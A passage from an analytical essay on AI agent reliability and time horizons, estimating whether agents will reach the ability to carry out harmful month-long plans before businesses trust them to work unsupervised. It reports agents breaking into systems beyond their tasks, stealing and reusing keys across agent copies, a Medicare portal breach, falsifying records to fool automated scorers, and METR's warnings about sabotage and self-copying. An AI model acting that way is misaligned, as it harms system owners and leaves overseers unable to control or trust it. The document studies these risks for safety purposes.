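Failing at a task may even make agents more likely to cause such harm. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If agents mostly break rules when they are stuck, those that get stuck more often will break more rules. Better agents will get stuck less often on today's tasks, but people will also give them harder ones.

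None of the cases was a catastrophe or a loss of human control. The harm was ordinary, and much of it was easy to repair. There is also no evidence that the agents had a lasting hostile aim; they were trying to pass a test or answer a question. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). METR found that when agents tried to falsify their records, the deception was aimed at the automated scorer, not people.

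Two findings make this less reassuring. First, the effects of an agent's aim outlasted the agent. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. On 19 July, copies of a different OpenAI model found keys the earlier agents had stolen and used them to regain control of the shared store. No single agent had to remember a plan in either case. Second, the habits came partly from training. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating and for probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and that both became more common as training went on.

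METR's conclusions about motives have limits. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had, and they noticed that it tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

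A stronger objection is that most of this happened in artificial conditions. In the hacking tests, the models lacked the safeguards customers get, and some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that its usual instructions can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task, and Anthropic says its product safeguards would have blocked what its models did. If so, ordinary customers face much less risk than the tests suggest. But the number of incidents also depends on the number of tasks. If agents misbehaved on one in 100 frustrating tasks in tests, and safeguards reduced this to one in 10,000, a million such tasks would still produce 100 incidents.

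The Medicare breach is harder to dismiss, because the agent was looking up statistics and nobody had asked it to hack anything. Similarly, in May an OpenAI agent in training tried to break into the shared software store because it could not open some links it needed for a spreadsheet. OpenAI says its research tests often run without its product safeguards, so this evidence is not about products either, but it does show that agents also behave this way outside hacking exercises.

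We cannot tell from these cases how often agents misbehave. Anthropic found breaches in about one run in 23,500, which is better than four nines, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, and most of the gap presumably comes from differences in the tests and in what each organisation counted. We cannot calculate a rate for the Medicare portal because no number of runs has been published.

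The disclosed cases are not a representative sample either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, and it wants developers to track such incidents systematically. Publicity favours dramatic cases, which makes agents look worse than they usually are. On the other hand, all the 2026 cases described here involve developers or testers that kept detailed records, reviewed them and published what they found. A company without such records would have no case to disclose, and a criminal whose agent got into a network unnoticed would have no reason to report it.

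## Which threshold is reached first, and by how long

The break-ins of 2026 establish which threshold was reached first for some ordinary harm, but they are little evidence about a harmful plan that would take a skilled person weeks. We can compare such a plan with office work by estimating how long an agent's 50% horizon must be for the agent to reach each threshold. The time between reaching one and reaching the other then depends on how fast horizons grow.

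### One scale for both thresholds

Suppose a commercial task takes an hour and a harmful plan takes a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. A business might stop reviewing the agent's work on the task when it reaches 99% reliability, or only at 99.9%. The agent might attempt the plan with a 50% chance of success, or wait for a 95% chance if it has a lot to lose.

The horizon it needs depends on the curve that links success to task length. The table uses three curves: a constant-hazard curve, a Weibull curve with *κ* = 0.7 (within the range Hamilton found), and METR's logistic curve with a steepness of 0.6, about what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply.

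| 50% horizon the agent needs, in hours | Constant hazard | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour task at 99% | 69 | 420 | 2,100 |
| One-hour task at 99.9% | 693 | 11,400 | 100,000 |
| Month-long plan at 50% | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| Month-long plan at 95% | 2,260 | 6,900 | 22,600 |

If horizons double every four months, we can turn these figures into an order and a gap:

| Task needs | Plan needs | Constant hazard | Weibull | Logistic |
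|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 50% | Harm first by 8 months | Harm first by 24 months | Harm first by 37 months |
| 99% | 50% | Commerce first by 5 months | Harm first by 5 months | Harm first by 15 months |
| 99.9% | 95% | Commerce first by 7 months | Harm first by 3 months | Harm first by 9 months |
| 99% | 95% | Commerce first by 20 months | Commerce first by 16 months | Commerce first by 14 months |

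With a constant hazard, the agent reaches the threshold for harm first only if the business is strict and the agent is willing to gamble. On the other two curves, it reaches that threshold first unless the business is lenient and the agent is cautious. Those curves are shallower, so an agent still fails occasionally at tasks far shorter than its horizon, and it needs a very long horizon to reach the last nines of reliability. The choice of curve doesn't affect a plan that needs only even odds, which requires a 50% horizon of 167 hours on all of them.

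These tables show how the order depends on the assumptions and are not forecasts. They assume the agent has the same hourly failure rate at both kinds of work, leave out the risk of capture, and extend each curve far beyond the data. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, while the largest figure in the first table is about fifty working years. It is hard to imagine an agent that has an even chance of completing fifty years of work but still fails one simple task in 1,000.

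### What changes the order

The logistic column depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. Counting Opus 4.6's failures on very short tasks as successes, as METR did in its refit, raises the steepness to about 0.92. In all four cases, the thresholds are then reached in the same order as under a constant hazard, although the second is nearly a tie.

METR also tried a version in which every model shares one slope. Of the versions it compared, this one best predicted data held back from the fitting. Its figures for Opus 4.6 imply a steepness of about 0.84. With that steepness, the first and last cases keep their order, but the two middle cases become close. The harm threshold is reached two months earlier in one, and the commercial threshold two months earlier in the other. Both gaps are well within the error of any of these estimates.

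More data of the present kind will not show which curve is right. Ord slightly favoured the Weibull curve over the logistic one, but only because he found it more plausible before considering the data. Hamilton estimated that telling the two apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR has 228.

The length of the plan matters as much as the curve. An agent has an even chance of completing a plan when its 50% horizon equals the plan's length, so the first two rows of the first table also give the longest plan on which it reaches even odds before it is reliable enough for the commercial task. If the business needs 99% reliability, a gambling agent reaches even odds first on any plan shorter than 69 hours, even under a constant hazard. AISI's The Last Ones takes an expert 20 hours, so the agent reaches even odds on an attack of that length first on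 all three curves.

Shorter commercial tasks have the opposite effect. Cutting the task from an hour to ten minutes divides the required horizon by six. Under a constant hazard, handling a ten-minute invoice with 99.9% reliability requires a horizon of about 115 hours, so agents would reach that threshold before they could complete the month-long plan at even odds.

Task length can also be hard to judge. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because anyone could split them among many workers. By the same reasoning, a year of invoices or a month of separate break-ins is a series of shorter tasks. The 167-hour figure applies only to a plan in which each part depends on what came before. If the agent can save its progress and retry a failed stage, it needs an even shorter horizon.

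Differences in difficulty between the commercial task and the harmful plan could outweigh all of this. METR found horizons at least 40 times shorter when agents had to operate ordinary software on a screen. If the commercial task requires this and the harmful plan does not, agents reach the commercial threshold another 21 months later, a delay longer than all but two of the gaps in the second table. A harmful plan that depends on deceiving alert people might be delayed by just as much, but nobody has measured a horizon for that.

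Forecasts of when agents will reach a one-month horizon also vary. METR's original trend pointed to 2030. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives September 2028 if horizons grow at a steady exponential rate and November 2027 if growth accelerates, and finds that both patterns fit past data equally well. With steady growth, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by five months for a task of average difficulty, but by 25 months for a task drawn at random. An attacker who can choose an easy target therefore has a much shorter wait than one who cannot.

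A METR researcher calls speculation about month-long horizons "fraught". METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most month-long human projects involve working with other people. An agent could have a 167-hour horizon on these tasks and still be unable to run a month-long fraud that required it to win over several employees.

### A forecast of month-long plans

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2026 tried to date both kinds of work in one model. The agent's 50% horizon, *h*, starts at five hours in February 2026 and doubles every seven months. Its success rate on a task of length *t* follows a Weibull curve:

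success rate = (1/2) to the power (*t*/*h*)^*κ*

The post sets *κ* at 0.7, so the hazard declines as a task goes on.

For commercial work, the model adds the cost of computing to the cost of having a person review every attempt. Review takes 20% as long as doing the task and costs $150 an hour. The agent becomes worth using when the cost per success, including failed attempts, falls below the cost of having a person do the work.

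| Date | 50% horizon | Chance of completing a month-long plan | Cost of a week-long task, compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5 hours | About 0% | 6.2 times |
| April 2027 | 20 hours | 5% | 1.1 times |
| November 2027 | 40 hours | 16% | 0.93 times |
| June 2028 | 80 hours | 32% | 0.72 times |
| January 2029 | 160 hours | 50% | 0.78 times |

The post concludes that companies will use agents for week-long jobs well before agents can carry out month-long plans of their own, and it expects the gap to leave some years for safety research. It also argues that *κ* will stay near 0.7 because current models cannot learn on the job. A person who gets through the first days of a project understands it better and makes fewer mistakes, whereas a model starts each step afresh, working from a growing record of what it has done. On this view, *κ* will fall only when somebody builds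 a different kind of model, so the post calls *κ* the variable to watch.

That depends heavily on *κ*, which nobody has measured well. Hamilton warned against overinterpreting the lack of a link between *κ* and model size, because the weaker models failed so quickly that there was little data to fit. Zhao showed that a *κ* below 1 may also reflect only the mixture of easy and hard tasks.

The post is also partly wrong about what *κ* does. At a fixed 50% horizon, a lower *κ* raises the success rate only on tasks longer than that horizon, and it doesn't change the date when a month-long plan reaches even odds. By the post's own formula, a 90% chance of completing a month-long plan requires a 50% horizon of about 2,360 hours at *κ* = 0.7 and about 6,900 hours at *κ* = 0.5. A lower *κ* therefore makes 90% harder to reach, although the post says an agent would need a *κ* well below 0.7 to complete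 such plans more than 90% of the time. A falling *κ* would help only an agent that attempts plans at less than even odds. A model that learned on the job would probably also have a longer 50% horizon, which would improve its chances at any level of risk.

Newer figures give earlier dates. If the time horizon starts at Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months, agents would have even odds of completing the month-long plan around May 2027 instead of January 2029. The extra time for safety research would shrink by 20 months, although this extrapolation is no more trustworthy than the original.

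The post's model assumes that a person checks every attempt at commercial work, so the agent never has to reach the commercial threshold as defined here. This is the model's most important weakness for deciding which threshold is reached first. On the post's own curve and pace, an agent would do a one-hour task with 99% reliability in about November 2029, ten months after it had even odds of carrying out the month-long plan. The post's order is therefore right for supervised work, but on the same assumptions it reverses for unsupervised work.

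The model is also too pessimistic about plans that agents divide into stages, because it allows only one attempt at each stage. In its example, ten agents with a 50% horizon of 40 hours each take a 16-hour stage of a 160-hour plan. Each agent has a 69% chance of success, so all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time, compared with 16% for one agent that attempts the whole plan. If agents can recognise a failed stage and attempt each one up to three times, the chance that all ten stages succeed rises to 75%, assuming that the attempts are independent. According to the post, a chain of short transactions with retries would almost certainly finish, but it would be a market of separate agents rather than a single plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit neither description, since they passed results to one another while working towards a shared aim.

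The post describes an agent that employs itself, a possibility raised in the comments on *Why I take short timelines seriously*. The agent sells freelance work and uses a second AI to filter out some of its mistakes, so that 64% of what it delivers is good. The post estimates an income of $2–3 million a year. It treats setting up the business as a 160-hour plan with a 16% chance of success in November 2027, or 83% after ten attempts. The post states that the customer behaviour behind these figures is invented. The 83% also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they would not be if the agent kept failing at the same step, such as opening a bank account. Still, the example shows that an agent can earn money without being reliable enough to trust, as long as its customers can easily reject bad work.

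### Research, where most failures cost little

The post also leaves out AI research, a kind of commercial work that tolerates failure and produces better AI. A company can try many ideas and keep the few that work. Suppose only 2% of an agent's ideas for improving a model are good. Out of 100 ideas, there is an 87% chance that at least one is good, and the company doesn't need to know beforehand which it will be.

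The company needs a test that can find the good ideas. If a quick experiment also passes 5% of the useless ideas, about five of them will pass alongside two good ones. A second independent test would remove nearly all the useless ones. The company can therefore make up for an unreliable agent by spending more on computing, as long as experiments are cheap and produce a clear score. This does not hold for all AI research. A full-scale training run may take months and cost a great deal, so a company won't try 100 of them.

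Agents have improved quickly at work that is easy to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and solved nearly all of the test fifteen months later.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports figures that Anthropic published in September 2026 on its own AI research and development. Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from less than 1% in February, which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large parts of the task under close direction, but it does none of the work fully autonomously.

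According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic made this index by sorting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so Anthropic's models were grading their own contribution. The index measures who does the work rather than how often the work is right, so it doesn't show how many nines of reliability Claude has.

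In research, Anthropic already relies on agents that take actions no person has approved, without having shown that they are reliable enough for unattended office work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review and passes about 50 of them to people. Staff may see much more while supervising their own agents, but most actions are checked only automatically before they take effect.

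OpenAI also described its progress in early September, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In *Research acceleration*, the company said that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Agents that need help that often can still be very useful, but they are far from reliable enough to be trusted to work alone.

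Independent evidence is less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases prove little, though they fit the distinction between work with a clear score and work that requires judgement. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, interprets OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as showing no improvement. If he is right, a company could hand more and more of its research to agents without the agents getting much better at it.

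The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's unreleased results and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR found that growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up and, with great uncertainty, attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

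METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants. This is good evidence that agents can speed up research considerably before anyone can leave them to do it alone. In informal polls, some staff thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. They could be right even if research as a whole went only twice as fast, which would happen if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. The staff may also have been too optimistic.

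Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledges that readers must trust its judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR added that Anthropic's measure of progress covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. METR also said that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

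### Risks before anyone buys the product

A developer does not need its customers' trust to use a new model in its own research. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that this makes testing before release a poor basis for managing AI risk. Such tests suit products that mainly endanger their users, like cars and toys. A powerful model could endanger other people before its release if an outsider steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues aims of its own. METR suggests that a misaligned model could sabotage research, copy itself to computers outside the company's control, or recruit human supporters, possibly during training.

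METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where governments require precautions long before there is any product. It wants developers to check a model for dangerous capabilities before using it widely inside the company, monitor its internal use, and tell the public about their precautions.

At the time this was mostly a prediction. The later attack on Hugging Face supports part of it, since most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. There is less evidence for more serious possibilities, such as sabotaging a research programme, which could require months of secrecy and therefore many nines of reliability.

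Faster research could be dangerous even if no agent sabotages it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 considered what might happen if AI fully automated research. METR (2026) objected in a May review that the report overlooked the possibility of a substantial speedup before full automation, which could add to the same danger. Half a year later, its own estimate of a doubled pace of research gave that objection some support.

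### What faster research does to the gap

Faster research would shorten the gap between the two thresholds if it improved every part of an agent's performance equally. In the first case in the second table, the thresholds are about two doublings of the horizon apart, which is eight months if the horizon doubles every four months and four months if it doubles every two. Both thresholds would also arrive sooner. If we start from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and assume a constant hazard, agents reach even odds of completing the harmful plan after 15 months at the slower pace and after eight months at the faster one.

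A slowdown would lengthen the gap. According to the forum post, investors might lose patience if agents cannot earn enough, and horizons might then double only every 14 months. The harmful plan would take more than four years to reach even odds, but the gap would be 29 months. A shorter gap is therefore not a good measure of safety. People need time to find out what agents have done, repair defences and pass laws, and most of that work does not speed up when research does. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover the Medicare breach. If horizons doubled every two months, then after a delay that long, the agents in use would have horizons almost twice as long as that of the agent responsible.

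There is also little reason to expect research to improve everything equally. Agents help most where experiments need few resources and produce a clear score, and measuring whether an agent sometimes completes a hard task takes far fewer resources than measuring whether it fails at an easy one once in 1,000 attempts. If agents do have the 99.5% reliability ceiling that one of METR's curves assumes, faster growth in time horizons will not get them to 99.9% any sooner.

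Customers will also want to see months of error-free work as evidence that an agent is reliable. Faster research doesn't shorten that test, and it makes a new model more likely to replace the old one before the test is over.

Developers have a strong reason to work on the last nines, because many customers will not pay for unattended work without them. They could use their research agents to work on rare failures, and simulated customers could supply far more test cases than real ones. If that succeeds, reliability might catch up quickly. But METR's evidence of faster progress comes mainly from tasks that are easy to check, and in the Princeton tests, reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. On that evidence, faster research is likely to bring the harm threshold forward by more than it does the date when businesses can trust agents to work alone.
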